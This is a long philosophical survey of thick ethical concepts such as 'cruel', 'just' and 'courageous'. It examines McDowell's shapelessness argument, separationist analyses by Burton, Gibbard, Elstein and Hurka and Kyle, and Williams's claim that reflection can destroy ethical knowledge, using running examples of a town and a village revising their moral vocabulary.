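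Someone could still produce a neutral description by listing every possible cruel act in full detail and joining the entries with "or". The list would cover all and only the cruel acts. Roberts says that a defender of irreducibly thick concepts has to deny that this list amounts to the property of cruelty, which requires a theory of what distinguishes properties from mere lists. Theo couldn't learn anything from the list anyway, since nobody could compile it without already knowing which acts were cruel.

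Roberts admits that there is no knockdown argument for or against Shapelessness, and McDowell himself claimed only that supervenience leaves it open. Shapelessness would explain why outsiders fail, but so would a more modest explanation, that the neutral pattern might exist but be too complicated for anyone to spot without being guided by the evaluations. Roberts describes an account of this kind, on which an outsider's success is very unlikely but not impossible. Nobody has run the experiment, and an outsider's failure would fit either explanation.

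### Does a consistent word need a pattern?

McDowell argued that non-cognitivists face a problem if they accept Shapelessness, the claim that evaluative words don't track neutral kinds. On their view, it would then be doubtful whether people who use these words are making judgments or just "sounding off".

Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist who replied to McDowell in 1981 and gave shapelessness its name, accepted it for some words but denied the consequence McDowell drew from it. People laugh at puns, pompous officials and men falling into ponds, and Blackburn saw no reason to expect in advance that funny things would have anything else in common. As Blomberg reports, he thought consistency in ethics requires us to worry when we react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between them, but doesn't require everything we disapprove of to be of one kind. People can meet this standard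 without any neutral pattern, so Theo's failure doesn't count against Blackburn's view that what groups the cases is only an attitude.

The standard is rather weak. A town that condemns the crab game but boils lobsters alive can always say that one happens on a beach and the other in a kitchen. Rejecting that excuse requires a moral judgment about which differences matter. Blackburn wouldn't have objected, since he wrote in 1984 that bad people moralize badly but needn't be confused. He also expected most moral concepts to have a neutral shape, because such concepts are easier to teach, and by 1998 he included "cruel" and "courageous" among them. He gave "funny", "gross" and "divine" as examples of words without a neutral shape.

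Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith went much further in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), where they argued against Shapelessness from the fact that we can learn moral words at all. A child hears "cruel" applied to a finite number of acts and then applies it to new ones. If the acts she learned from had nothing in common, she could only guess at the next one. Since she doesn't just guess, there must be a pattern. The pattern ought to be in the neutral facts, because those lead us to our verdicts. We think a woman did wrong when we hear that she broke a promise, change our minds when we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change them back when it turns out that many more people died as a result. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reports their related charge that Shapelessness violates the platitude that predicates apply to things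 because of how those things are, and offers a limited defence of Shapelessness against it.

One reply is that the pattern the child picks up is evaluative. The cruel acts in her lessons were alike in being cruel, and with the right upbringing she came to see this. But only movement and sound ever reached her eyes and ears. If she can reliably sort new acts on that basis, it seems that something in the movements and sounds, together with what she knows of the circumstances, must be guiding her.

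Jonathan Dancy took this worry more seriously in his 1998 reply. As Blomberg summarises it, he appealed to connectionist models, which are networks that learn to classify from examples without being given a rule, and to prototype theories, on which people classify things by their resemblance to typical examples rather than by a single shared feature. Both suggest that it is at least possible for an ordinary physical creature to master a shapeless concept. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could respond that a trained network does embody a pattern, since it assigns every input a definite classification. Whether that pattern is a real similarity among the cruel acts, or only a fact about the network, depends on how much we demand of a similarity. McDowell demanded one that somebody could recognise as a similarity from outside, which the pattern argument doesn't establish.

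It establishes even less about revision. Suppose a neutral pattern does run through every act the town has ever called cruel. Many other patterns will fit the same acts, just as both "plus" and "quus" fit Jones's sums, so Theo could choose one that fits every past case and still disagree with the whole town about a new case tomorrow.

### Is "cruel" any different from "painful"?

Väyrynen grants that outsiders might fail but argues that evaluation may not be the reason. Kirchin said that our concept of kindness might "outrun" any non-ethical description of kind acts, and he assumed that a concept like *is a monarch* wouldn't behave this way. Väyrynen thinks many ordinary concepts do. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms, and it's hard to see how anyone could say what all painful experiences have in common without using "painful" or a close synonym.

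Biologists who study the form of organisms classify structures partly by their role in development. Knocking out a gene may make no difference to a structure, because other genes can do the same job, while removing a small group of cells may wreck it. These classifications may therefore not match any grouping of genes or cells, but that wouldn't show that they express approval or blame.

On this view, the fact that nobody can state the extension of "cruel" without the concept of cruelty is enough to explain Theo's failure. That would be true whether or not "cruel" is evaluative. Premise (2) is the stronger claim that Theo needs to understand the *evaluative point*. The examples about dogs, parties and spinal taps support only the weaker claim that he needs to understand cruelty. To reach premise (2), McDowell's defenders have to show independently that understanding cruelty involves understanding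 why people condemn it. They may well be able to, given how often "needlessly" and "appropriate" turned up in the attempts at a rule. But Väyrynen is right that the outsider's failure doesn't show that the two kinds of understanding are connected.

McDowell might welcome the comparison, because he said much the same about arithmetic. He could hold that people must be immersed in a practice to follow *any* of its concepts, and that no practice needs a justification from outside. Väyrynen replies that this view is highly controversial and that most philosophers who rely on Shapelessness show no sign of accepting it. He also notes that mental concepts may be shapeless in physical terms, and that this has had no dramatic consequences in the philosophy of mind.

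He also has a more direct objection. Many thick words are sensitive to context, as "old" is when applied to redwoods and to bumblebees. The things people correctly call old across different contexts have no age in common, but those in a single context may all be above a certain age. "Selfish" may work the same way. Suppose a context settles how strongly someone has to favour their own happiness to count as selfish, for example by choosing some happiness for themselves over ten units more for others. Then everyone who counts as selfish in that context exceeds a threshold that we can describe neutrally. A hiring committee that has agreed to put clarity and originality ahead of rigour could likewise extend "good philosopher" from one case to the next.

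This is plausible for a committee that has already agreed. But people who want to revise a concept usually disagree about the standard itself, such as how much self-preference is too much or whether carelessness can be cruel. Väyrynen sets such disputes aside, reasonably for his purposes, because a word has no definite extension until its users have settled them. His neutral description is therefore available only after the revision is over.

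### What guides the change when a concept is revised

Revision happens in new cases, or in old ones that people have begun to see differently, and these are the cases McDowell's outsider is supposed to get wrong. The town's criterion for cruelty was making another creature suffer for fun. Theo could have learned this criterion in an afternoon and concluded from it that the man who left his dog without water wasn't cruel. Someone who understood what the townspeople hated about the crab game might have seen the change coming. If they hated the children's indifference to the crabs' suffering, they could be expected to call the dog owner cruel too.

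If the argument works, people have to rely on their grasp of the concept's evaluative point to revise it, because a description fixed in advance can't guide the change. Some redefinitions then look more like corrections. The townspeople would have understood cruelty better than their own criterion expressed it, and they would have learned from the dog owner's case that the criterion was too narrow.

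McDowell's argument is compatible with a value lasting, but it counts against trying to preserve the value by tying condemnation to a fixed list of features. Sooner or later the list would cover acts that nobody had reason to condemn, or miss acts that people did have reason to condemn. To go on hating the same thing, a community would have to let its description of cruelty change as new cases came up.

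It is hard to know whether people who extend a thick concept to new cases are still applying the same concept. One town might extend "cruel" to neglect, another to eating meat and a third to giving failing grades, each confident that it is using the word as before. On McDowell's view, nobody can settle which town is right by consulting a neutral description. The towns have to argue about what is hateful in cruelty, and a town whose values had slowly drifted would argue as sincerely as one whose values had not.

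People might also keep the ability to classify things under a concept while its evaluative point changes. Croom distinguishes a concept's evaluative *point*, which he takes to be that certain actions call for some evaluation or other, from its *direction*, which is whether that evaluation is for or against. Someone raised to admire determination in the face of conflict could later deplore it and still pick out the same actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for a bigger change, in which people keep a concept but give it a new evaluative point, and adds that if they could do this, the old point was never essential to the concept.

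Croom's distinction makes revaluation easy to understand, but it leaves the evaluative point too thin to guide anyone. Knowing that a man's treatment of his dog calls for some evaluation doesn't tell the townspeople whether to call it cruel. They need something richer, such as the idea that cruelty is a failure to care enough about another creature's suffering. This covers both the children and the dog owner, and a critic could say it is the sort of general description that McDowell said nobody could give. McDowell's defenders would reply that the word "enough" is itself evaluative.

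## Analyses that split a thick concept into description and evaluation

McDowell's outsider fails to learn "cruel" because every rule he tries needs a word like "needlessly" or "enough". A separationist can accept this and put the evaluative word into the analysis, as Elstein and Hurka did in *From Thick to Thin* (2009). They think McDowell and Williams refuted only the crudest kind of split, in which a description fully determines what the word applies to and the evaluation is added on, as with a slur for Germans.

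If the meaning of a thick word only partly fixes its extension, and people's values determine the rest, a community could substantially revise which acts it counts as cruel without changing what "cruel" means.

### Burton's particular instances

Stephan Burton's 1992 analysis is the shortest of these. On this analysis, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a thick term means "x is E in virtue of some particular instance of D", where E is an evaluation and D is a description. For "selfish", E might be "bad in a certain way" and D might be "giving priority to oneself over others".

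The words "particular instance" in Burton's analysis allow putting oneself first to be bad in some cases and not in others, depending on details that aren't part of the word's meaning. Without them, selfish acts would simply be D and therefore bad, so everything that fitted D would be selfish, and an outsider could learn the word from D alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who takes a benefit for herself when two other people could each have had one just as large may not count as selfish, but she might if there were seven others.

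When people revise which acts they count as selfish, the evaluation (E) and the description (D) stay the same, and only their judgments about which instances of D are bad change. They blame the newly included acts too, because counting an act as selfish requires judging it bad. But the formula doesn't specify which details of an act are relevant. If people can identify those details only by drawing on their existing grasp of selfishness, the analysis is circular.

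Burton's analysis also makes each verdict largely independent of the others. According to Elstein and Hurka, he denied that the good cases share some narrower property that always makes things good. On his view, even equality would make some distributions good and not others. If so, deciding that the man who left his dog without water was cruel doesn't commit the townspeople to any general view about neglectful owners.

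### Gibbard on "lewd"

The evaluation in such a formula needn't be a bare "good" or "bad". In 1992 Allan Gibbard built an analysis of "lewd" around a feeling he called "L-censoriousness", the special mixture of shock and censure that people feel towards lewdness. Elstein and Hurka quote his formula. Roughly, a person who calls an act lewd is saying that:

1. The act goes beyond certain limits on sexual display, and L-censoriousness towards the agent is warranted for that reason.
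2. Going beyond those limits generally warrants the feeling.
3. It does so either on no further grounds or on grounds that have to do with sexual displays in particular.

The formula rules out some uses, since nobody can properly call wife-beating or intellectual arrogance lewd, but it doesn't fix where the limits are. A community that used to draw the line at bare knees and now draws it at nudity can therefore mean the same thing by "lewd" throughout. The formula also suggests that a woman who accepts that Eklund's dance is an overt sexual display but sees nothing wrong with it can deny that it is lewd, because fitting the description doesn't guarantee that censure is warranted.

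Blackburn thought this put too much into the word's meaning. Davis (2026) explains that Blackburn didn't think the word had to express censure, since people can find a carnival or a pop star lewd and enjoy it. Blackburn also thought that claims about warrant stay in the background until somebody challenges the speaker.

Gibbard's analysis may also be circular. If we can identify L-censoriousness only as the feeling that goes with finding things lewd, it's hard to check whether people once felt about knees what they now feel about nudity. Elstein and Hurka replace the feeling with "wrong", which makes Gibbard's analysis an instance of their own.

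### Leaving the properties blank: "distributively just"

One of Elstein and Hurka's two patterns gives only the general type of feature that matters and leaves the exact features blank. Their example is "distributively just". A distribution is just, on this analysis, if:

1. It is good.
2. It has some properties X, Y and Z, which the formula doesn't specify.
3. X, Y and Z belong to it as a distribution, as the pattern of shares does.
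4. Any distribution with X, Y and Z is good because of them.

The blanks in the description are meant to explain how people can disagree about justice. Suppose one person thinks that just distributions of happiness are equal and another thinks they reward merit. If "just" contained a complete description, the two would be using different concepts, so they couldn't be disagreeing about whether one concept applied. With the blanks, they share a concept and disagree about how to complete its description.

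The formula still rules out some uses. It would be a misuse to call helping a stranger distributively just, because that isn't a distribution, or to call a distribution just on the grounds that generous people brought it about. Other cases are unclear. If a utilitarian says that just distributions are the ones that produce the most happiness, Elstein and Hurka see no settled answer to whether he has a rival view of justice or has given up on justice.

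Jonathan Dancy, objecting to Gibbard, said he didn't understand how a word could have "not enough descriptive meaning", since any amount is enough to be the whole meaning of some word. Elstein and Hurka agree that the descriptive meaning of "just" picks something out by itself, namely all distributions, but it isn't enough to pick out the just ones.

Suppose a village has twelve sacks of grain to divide among three widows. One lost her crop in a flood, and the other two have most of what they need in store. At first the villagers think that equality makes a distribution good, so they say that four sacks each would be just. Over the years they come to think that shares should follow need. They now say that it would be just to give eight sacks to the widow who lost her crop and two to each of the others, and that four each would not be just.

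All four lines of the formula have stayed the same. Before and after the change, villagers who call a division just are calling it good, saying that its pattern of shares makes it good, and committing themselves to approving of any other division with the same pattern. They have changed only how they would fill in the blanks, from "equal" to "proportional to need", and neither phrase was part of the meaning of "just". The villagers have therefore reversed their verdict on these widows without changing what "just" means or the approval it expresses.

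On this account, people approve of what the new list describes before they apply the word to it, so their approval doesn't have to carry over from the old list. The villagers had to decide that eight, two and two was a good division before they could call it just. In Stevenson's story about "culture", people used the word to praise others before anyone had given a reason to admire them.

Elstein and Hurka distinguish a word's intended extension, which depends on what speakers believe to be good, from its actual extension, which depends on what is good. The villagers have changed only the intended extension of "just". They have corrected a mistake if need is what makes distributions good, and made one if equality is. In the first case, eight, two and two was just all along, as the crab game was always cruel. What looked like a redefinition of "just" is therefore a correction or an error, but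 about value rather than about crabs. A non-cognitivist can use the same formula but would describe the change as one of attitude.

### An evaluation inside the description: "courageous"

Elstein and Hurka don't think that blanks are enough for the virtues and vices. The Spartans who held the pass at Thermopylae accepted death and were courageous. Someone who refuses a robber's demand for "A nickel or your life" also accepts death, but he is foolhardy, because a nickel isn't worth dying for. So their other pattern puts a second evaluation inside the description. An act is courageous if:

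1. It is good.
2. In doing it, the agent accepts harm, or a risk of harm, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm.
3. Any act that fits (2) is good because it does.

Line (1) is the global evaluation, and "goods" in line (2) is the embedded one.

Suppose a woman gives up her career to protest against a wrong her company has done, and the protest will achieve nothing further. Her neighbours care only about results, so they call her foolhardy. Later they come to believe that symbolic acts are valuable in themselves, and they call her courageous. The formula and the facts about what she did and gave up are the same in both cases. Only the neighbours' belief about the value of symbolic acts has changed, which is a belief about what is good and not about courage.

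The list can also shrink. A town that thinks honour is worth more than life will call a duellist courageous. If the townspeople's grandchildren think honour is worth very little, they should call him a fool, provided that courage requires a goal that is actually good. Elstein and Hurka leave open whether it does, or whether it's enough that the agent believes the goal is good and isn't to blame for the belief. If blameless belief is enough, the grandchildren can still admire the duellist's courage while thinking that his goal wasn't worth dying for.

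Changes of degree work in the same way. On this account, nepotism means favouring one's children's happiness over strangers' by more than is appropriate. A mother who cares twenty times as much about her child's happiness as about a stranger's is nepotistic if the appropriate ratio is ten to one, but not if it's thirty to one.

Elstein and Hurka also apply the pattern to "cruel", in reply to Hilary Putnam. Putnam had pointed out that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel, and that someone who debauches a talented young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel without causing obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka suggest that cruelty means causing some *evil*, out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons weren't indifferent to the pain they caused, and the waste of a great talent is an evil or something close to one.

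By this definition, the man who left his dog without water was cruel all along, provided that never thinking about the dog's thirst counts as indifference.

### Kyle's Expansion View

Burton, like Elstein and Hurka, says that a thing is good or bad *because of* some feature. In 2020 Brent Kyle argued that separationists don't need this explanatory link. His Expansion View starts from the way context fills out short predicates. "Chuck is ready" can mean that Chuck is ready to party or ready for work. Kyle thinks thick concepts are thin ones filled out in a similar way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, "admirable" means worthy of admiration, "kind" means something like good to someone as an end, and "courageous" means something like true to a good cause despite risk.

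The description still contains "good", so when people change their minds about which causes are good, they will also change whom they call courageous, as happened with the protester. But the encyclopedia points out that many reckless acts fit the description too. A man who runs back into a burning house for the family photographs is reckless, yet he is true to a good cause despite risk.

Kyle could require that the cause be good enough to justify the risk, which is how Hurka distinguishes courage from foolhardiness. We could apply that requirement without already understanding courage, but it may not be enough. Suppose a woman dives off a cliff to save a drowning child when there is a boat tied up beside her. The child's life is worth the risk, but the dive is still reckless because she could have rowed. We can add "when there is no safer way", but then someone will find another case, and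 after enough additions it starts to look as if we are using our understanding of courage to choose the clauses. The diver raises the same problem for Elstein and Hurka's formula, unless we replace it with their looser remark that the reasons for accepting the harm must outweigh the reasons against.

Kyle offers these analyses only as rough approximations. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a failed analysis doesn't show that a concept can't be analyzed, because our language may lack the words to state the analysis. That's fair, but it also means that no counterexample to a particular analysis could be strong evidence against the general view that thick concepts can be split into description and evaluation.

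### Filling in the blanks without the thick concept

A similar worry about circularity applies to "distributively just". If we can identify the patterns that make distributions good only by asking which distributions are just, the formula relies on the concept it was supposed to explain.

Elstein and Hurka consider a version of this objection about integrity, which they analyze as sticking to a significantly good goal despite distractions and temptations. A nonseparationist might say that we need judgments about integrity to tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters for integrity. They reply that, if so, someone could know a goal was worth dying for without knowing whether it was worth sticking to. If Greece was worth the Spartans' lives, refusing a bribe to abandon it would surely have shown integrity, and this is easy to explain if the same goodness matters in both cases. They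 allow that people sometimes learn what is good by thinking about courage or benevolence, but they think the goodness of the goal explains why the act is courageous, not the reverse.

This is a good reply for courage and integrity, because people assess goals for all sorts of purposes. It works less well for justice. Suppose a host gives his guests bigger helpings than he takes himself. The division is good, arguably because of its pattern, so the formula seems to count it as just, but most people would call it generous instead. We could add that the division must be good *as a matter of justice*, but then nobody could fill in the formula's blanks without already having the concept.

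The first of Davis's two further objections is that once an outsider has noticed that the insiders call equal distributions just, she can copy them indefinitely without seeing why equality matters to them. This seems right as long as the insiders don't change their minds. In the village, she would have copied them correctly until the year they began to divide grain by need, when she would have been wrong about the widows. So the objection counts against Elstein and Hurka's claim to have captured McDowell's point about outsiders, but it does not affect their account of revision.

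The other objection is that what makes a distribution just depends on what is being distributed. Davis thinks that places at school are justly distributed only if everyone has one, while places at the Olympics should go by merit, and that "just" expresses the same concept in both cases. But in the formula, X, Y and Z make *any* distribution good. Elstein and Hurka could fill the blanks with a more complicated property, such as being equal for schooling and based on merit for sport. They already accept that what is being distributed matters, since they say it would be a misuse to complain of injustice because some people have hairier forearms than others. But the more complicated the property, the less we learn from the formula about what the cases have in common.

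### Is the formula what speakers mean?

Kazankov doubts that the version with blanks gives the meaning of any actual thick word. He draws an analogy with "water", which people who knew no chemistry could have introduced by pointing to a sample and saying that "water" refers to whatever has the same composition. This would have told them how to use the word, but on the causal theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, its meaning comes from the stuff itself, H2O, rather than from that instruction. Likewise, Elstein and Hurka's formula might help people to find the property of distributive justice without being the meaning of "distributively just". To show that it is the meaning, Elstein and Hurka would need to defend descriptivism, the rival theory that a word refers to whatever best fits the description speakers associate with it.

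Kazankov argues against descriptivism with the case of a community that has always believed just distributions reward individual desert. Its members then realise that they overlooked the role of luck in things such as talent and upbringing. They would naturally say that they had been wrong about what justice is. But if "just" meant "good because it rewards desert", they would have to conclude that nothing was just.

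This is a problem for a description that mentions desert, but Elstein and Hurka's formula doesn't mention it. On their account, the community filled in the formula's blanks wrongly and can say so, just as the villagers can about equal shares. The objection works only if people associate "just" with the specific description, as they might in a community where nobody has ever questioned desert.

Causal theories have their own difficulty with revision. If a word refers to the main source of its current use, then the villagers' "just" first referred to equal shares and later to shares by need, so the old and new villagers weren't contradicting each other. Kazankov discusses a similar case where people on Earth use "just" mainly for equal distributions and people on a twin planet use it mainly for distributions by desert. He argues that the two groups can still disagree about how to use the word,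 because both want it to pick out whatever makes distributions good. On the causal theory he prefers, a word's reference depends on how people introduced it and changes only when a community gives up the original description. If the villagers still want "just" to pick out what makes distributions good, a new pattern of use doesn't change what it refers to. So even on these theories, whether the villagers are still talking about the same thing depends on something very like Elstein and Hurka's formula.

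Kazankov's other objection would apply even if speakers did mean the formula. Elstein and Hurka wanted to show that the evaluation in a thick concept can be reduced to thin concepts like good and bad. Suppose John Rawls was right that a just distribution gives everyone the widest basic liberties that all can share, and allows inequalities only if there is fair equality of opportunity and they benefit the worst off most. Someone who knew this could apply "distributively just" more reliably than someone who knew only the formula. But according to Kazankov, "liberties", "fair" and "benefit" are also thick. If they belong in the best account of what is just, thin concepts aren't enough to capture the evaluation in "distributively just".

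The villagers face a small version of this problem. How much grain a widow needs depends mostly on how much she has to eat, but what a child needs from a school depends on what a good life requires.

Elstein and Hurka could answer that the blanks may contain evaluations as long as those are thin. A benefit, for example, would be something good for a person. Kazankov finds this plausible for integrity but not for "cruel", because he thinks that cruel acts inflict *disproportionate* harm and that "disproportionate harm" is thick. This may not be his best example, since harm might be disproportionate when it is worse than any good it serves, which is only a comparison of good and bad. "Fair" looks much harder to replace with thin terms. Kazankov allows that some thick concepts may reduce to thin ones and others may not.

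Kazankov instead thinks the formula explains why people want the word, which may differ from what the word refers to. Imagine a community that cares about salt because it flavours food and supplies minerals. Sodium chloride does both, but if another substance took its place and did both equally well, people would use that instead. Similarly, people want "distributively just" to pick out whatever makes distributions good, so that they can praise distributions that have it. On this view, people who stop applying the word to equal shares and start applying it to shares by need still use it to express approval because they want it for the same purpose, whether or not approval is part of its meaning. The approval would last only as long as people wanted a word for that purpose.

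### How much stays the same

The villagers completely changed their minds about how to divide the grain, but they kept the word "just", its meaning and their approval of whatever they call just. That constancy requires very little. Suppose they next decide that a distribution is good when the tallest person gets everything. They can now call a division of twelve, nothing and nothing just. They still approve of it for its pattern of shares, so by the formula they haven't misused the word, even though they no longer care about whatever once mattered to them in equality or need. The formula guarantees that "just" will praise the distributions they favour, but it puts almost no limit on which ones those are, because "good" is thin and its meaning doesn't specify what makes things good.

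More of the meaning of "courageous" stays fixed when the concept is revised. The agent must still accept harm for something that outweighs it, and a change in what people count as good should also appear elsewhere. If a town starts calling duellists courageous because it has come to value honour, its people should also admire those who defend their honour at no risk, and perhaps help them with money. If they do neither, they probably haven't changed their minds about honour, and something else explains the new use of "courageous".

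The formulas also make revaluation difficult. In Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "selfish" as applied to acts, the first component is that the act is wrong. A believer in unrestrained markets who still calls the same acts selfish but sees nothing wrong with any of them is then either contradicting herself or using a different concept. Elstein and Hurka know that Blackburn would deny that such words contain a fixed evaluation, but they choose to assume that the words do.

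If there are truths about what is good, the actual extension of "just" doesn't change when the villagers change their minds. But that doesn't help them judge correctly what is just. Their judgments could become less accurate with every generation while they went on using the word with the same meaning and approval.

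## The view that thick concepts have no separate parts

When the villagers changed their minds about how to divide the grain, Elstein and Hurka could say that one part of "just" stayed the same, the approval in the word "good". Defenders of Inseparability think thick concepts have no such part. On their view, if the town changes what it counts as cruel, there is no separate blame that carries over to the things it now calls cruel.

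Defenders of this view also have to explain how a concept without separate parts can be both descriptive and evaluative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would be contradictory for a concept to be both wholly evaluative and wholly non-evaluative. Defenders have given several explanations, which differ on whether a concept could survive if it no longer expressed blame.

### Williams and Putnam on fact and value

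Williams thought that the evaluation in a thick concept affects what the word applies to. People have an interest in picking out cowards, for example, and that interest guides them when they decide whether another frightened soldier is one. On Hare's account, as Williams described it, a thick concept is a description with "a prescriptive flag" attached, and the flag does not affect what the word applies to.

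Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, made a similar case with "cruel". If someone tells a parent that her child's teacher is very cruel, they are criticizing him as a teacher and as a man. Calling him a very cruel person and a very good teacher would be baffling without further explanation. Yet a historian can use the word simply to explain what happened, by writing that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions. Putnam thought that even the historian depends on evaluation, because she must grasp it imaginatively, as Williams required of an outside observer.

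Hare used a story to argue against this view. A schoolboy spat in a classmate's face, and the classmate hit him. The teacher told the classmate that hitting him was rude, and he agreed with a grin. Hare concluded that a person can accept that an act is rude without thinking any worse of it. Putnam replied that the classmate could have meant that there is something wrong with rudeness but that the other boy deserved it. People bother to say that it is sometimes right to be rude, but not that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant, because rudeness normally counts against an act.

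This is a good answer to Hare, but it doesn't favour Inseparability. Elstein and Hurka could also say that the badness in "rude" was outweighed. Putnam's main argument against splitting "cruel" was that nobody can give its descriptive meaning without using the word or a synonym, but Elstein and Hurka don't claim to give a complete description.

### What makes such a concept evaluative?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Dancy answers that thick concepts matter to action in their own right. If water matters to what a woman should do, we can explain why by saying that she is thirsty or stranded in a desert, but if it matters that an act would be courageous, we don't need a further explanation. Someone who could sort courageous acts from others but had no idea what difference courage might make wouldn't fully have the concept. That difference can vary. Rudeness is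 usually inappropriate, but sometimes it doesn't matter or the situation demands it. So if the town decides that neglect can be cruel, Dancy's account implies that the cruelty will matter to how people should act, but not that it will count against neglect exactly as it counted against the crab game.

Williams himself would have trouble accepting that courage has practical relevance of its own. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with her motivations, so the relevance of courage depends on what she cares about, just as the relevance of water does. Objectionable concepts are another problem. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display will deny that an act's lewdness matters, and if "lewd" can lack practical relevance of its own, it's unclear why "courageous" must have it.

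Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compared thick concepts to colours in 2013, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* explains. Red things are coloured, but we can't analyse "red" as "coloured" plus some other feature, because the only feature that would work is redness itself. Likewise, brutality is a specific way of being bad, and the only thing we could add to "bad" to get "brutal" is brutality itself. Calling something brutal describes it more specifically than calling it bad, and also condemns it, because whatever is brutal is bad in at least one respect.

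If "cruel" is related to "bad" as "red" is to "coloured", its blame can't be separated from it, because whatever is cruel must be bad. So if the man who left his dog without water was cruel, he did something bad. But the comparison doesn't help the townspeople decide whether he *was* cruel. It also rules out revaluation, so a believer in unrestrained markets who calls an act selfish and sees nothing bad in it has either made a mistake or changed the concept.

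The analogy is imperfect. An act can be both selfish and brutal, whereas nothing can be red and yellow all over. It's also unclear whether cruelty is a way of being bad or a way of being wrong, and no similar question arises about colours. The most serious difficulty is that many philosophers think a thick concept's valence can change with context, whereas a red thing can't fail to be coloured. Harcourt and Thomas could borrow Putnam's reply and say that justified rudeness is still bad in one respect. That is plausible for the schoolboy but less so for two old friends who enjoy insulting each other.

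Debbie Roberts starts from the properties that concepts pick out. She holds that a property such as tactfulness is evaluative if it has an intrinsic link to human concerns and if many different features can make an act tactful, with none necessary and none enough without further conditions. This would make some revision easy, since people could discover a new way of being cruel without changing the concept of cruelty. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that evolutionary fitness seems to meet the same conditions, even though biologists who call a beetle fit aren't evaluating it in the relevant sense.

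Kirchin worries that even saying a thick concept "unites" description and evaluation suggests two things joined together. He thinks "wicked" is as purely evaluative as "bad", only more specific. To defend this, he needs a broad notion of evaluation. On what he calls the conservative view, a concept is evaluative only if every use of it expresses a clear positive or negative stance. On his own liberal view, a use can be evaluative without expressing either. He counts "macabre" and "grotesque" as evaluative, suggests that even "similar" might be, and accepts that many concepts are neither clearly evaluative nor clearly non-evaluative.

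Kirchin must then explain what evaluation is if it need not be for or against anything. He suggests that whether a concept is evaluative is a matter of judgment, which probably depends on how central its positive and negative uses are to our understanding of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it unclear whether this expands the set of evaluative concepts or just leaves many concepts unclassified.

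Kirchin also thinks that the same thick concept can express approval in one case and disapproval in another. He can therefore allow that the believer in unrestrained markets still has the concept *selfish*, which Harcourt and Thomas can't easily do. The drawback is that showing that "cruel" is evaluative after a revision wouldn't show that it still condemns anything.

### The hypertraditional society

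Williams asked what happens to thick concepts when people begin to question the way of life those concepts belong to. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members all share their thick concepts and rarely reflect on them. They don't use general terms such as "good" and "bad". Suppose they have a word, F, for something like pushing oneself forward in front of one's elders, and the headman says that a certain boy is F.

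Williams thought the headman might know that the word applies to the boy. A person who sees a die come up six knows that it did, partly because she would have believed it was a four if it had come up four. The headman's belief can be sensitive to the facts in the same way. If he learned that the boy spoke at his grandfather's request, he would take the word back.

A visiting anthropologist who understands F without sharing the society's outlook won't call the boy F herself, but she may still be able to agree that the headman spoke truly. Williams compared her to an outsider at a school where only members may call a certain building "Weeds". The outsider can't say that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can say that a pupil who said so was right. Williams admitted that the anthropologist's case is harder, because she has no independent word for what F picks out.

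Now someone in the society asks whether this is a good way to judge boys. On what Williams called the objectivist model, the headman's judgment already implied an answer, much as a remark about the stars has implications that astronomers can contradict. The society almost certainly didn't know that answer, so the headman probably never had knowledge. On the nonobjectivist model, F is part of a way of living, and the headman can apply it correctly without taking a position on whether people should live that way. He then has knowledge, but he may lose it once the question is asked. If people stop being able to think in terms of F, they can no longer form beliefs about who is F, and Williams doubted that their new, more general thoughts would amount to knowledge. He concluded that, in ethics, "reflection can destroy knowledge".

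Williams thought people would look back on the old beliefs as an anthropologist does, as knowledge they don't share. He didn't mean that the beliefs became false or that nobody had ever known them. People might also gain a better understanding of history and human nature, and he thought trying to suppress reflection to protect the old knowledge would be disastrous.

Moore (2003) explains in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* that the argument needs Inseparability. If F were a neutral description with disapproval added, people who stopped disapproving could still know the neutral fact and express it in another word. But not every version of Inseparability supports the argument. If F were a way of being bad, as on Harcourt and Thomas's account, the headman's judgment would imply that the boy had done something bad. Anyone who later rejected that implication would have to say that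 the headman was wrong, so there would have been no knowledge to destroy.

Moore offers an analogy to show that Williams's claim is at least coherent. Before 1969, people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but we can't share their knowledge, because our position in time has changed. In the ethical case, people's outlook has changed. But time passes whatever anybody does, whereas people sometimes return to old outlooks. Moore replies that using a thick concept takes confidence. Suppose people used one to draw a distinction they thought matched a genetic difference, and then learned there was no such difference. They could hardly go back to drawing the distinction with any conviction while they remembered why they had stopped. Even so, he is sceptical of Williams's claim that reflection prevents a return.

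Pryor (2009), in *Thick Concepts, Reflection, and the Loss of Ethical Knowledge*, gives a more general reason for the loss of confidence. When people ask whether a thick concept is the best one for regulating their social life, any favourable answer they find is empty or circular, and realising this can weaken their trust in the concept. But this applies to "cruel" as much as to "chaste". Williams later gave chastity as an example of a concept modern societies have given up or drifted away from, whereas people have reflected on cruelty for centuries and still condemn it. Pryor's explanation would need something more to account for this difference.

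### Keeping the concept without the old outlook

Mark Richard and Väyrynen doubt that people who lose their convictions must lose the concept too. A woman who stops admiring chastity can still tell which characters in a Victorian novel are chaste. She might stop using the concept, or change its evaluation and use "chaste" to criticize people who are afraid of pleasure. If she can do either and still have the same concept, admiration was never essential to it, and she hasn't lost her knowledge of who is chaste.

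Williams could answer that she is now in the anthropologist's position, understanding a concept that isn't hers. Whether she still "has" it may sound like a question about words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it unclear what Williams thought grasping or losing a concept involves. New cases make the disagreement more substantial. Suppose someone asks her whether a man who exchanges explicit messages with a stranger he will never meet is chaste. People who value chastity can ask themselves whether this conflicts with what they admire in it, while she has to work out what they would say or apply a rule of her own.

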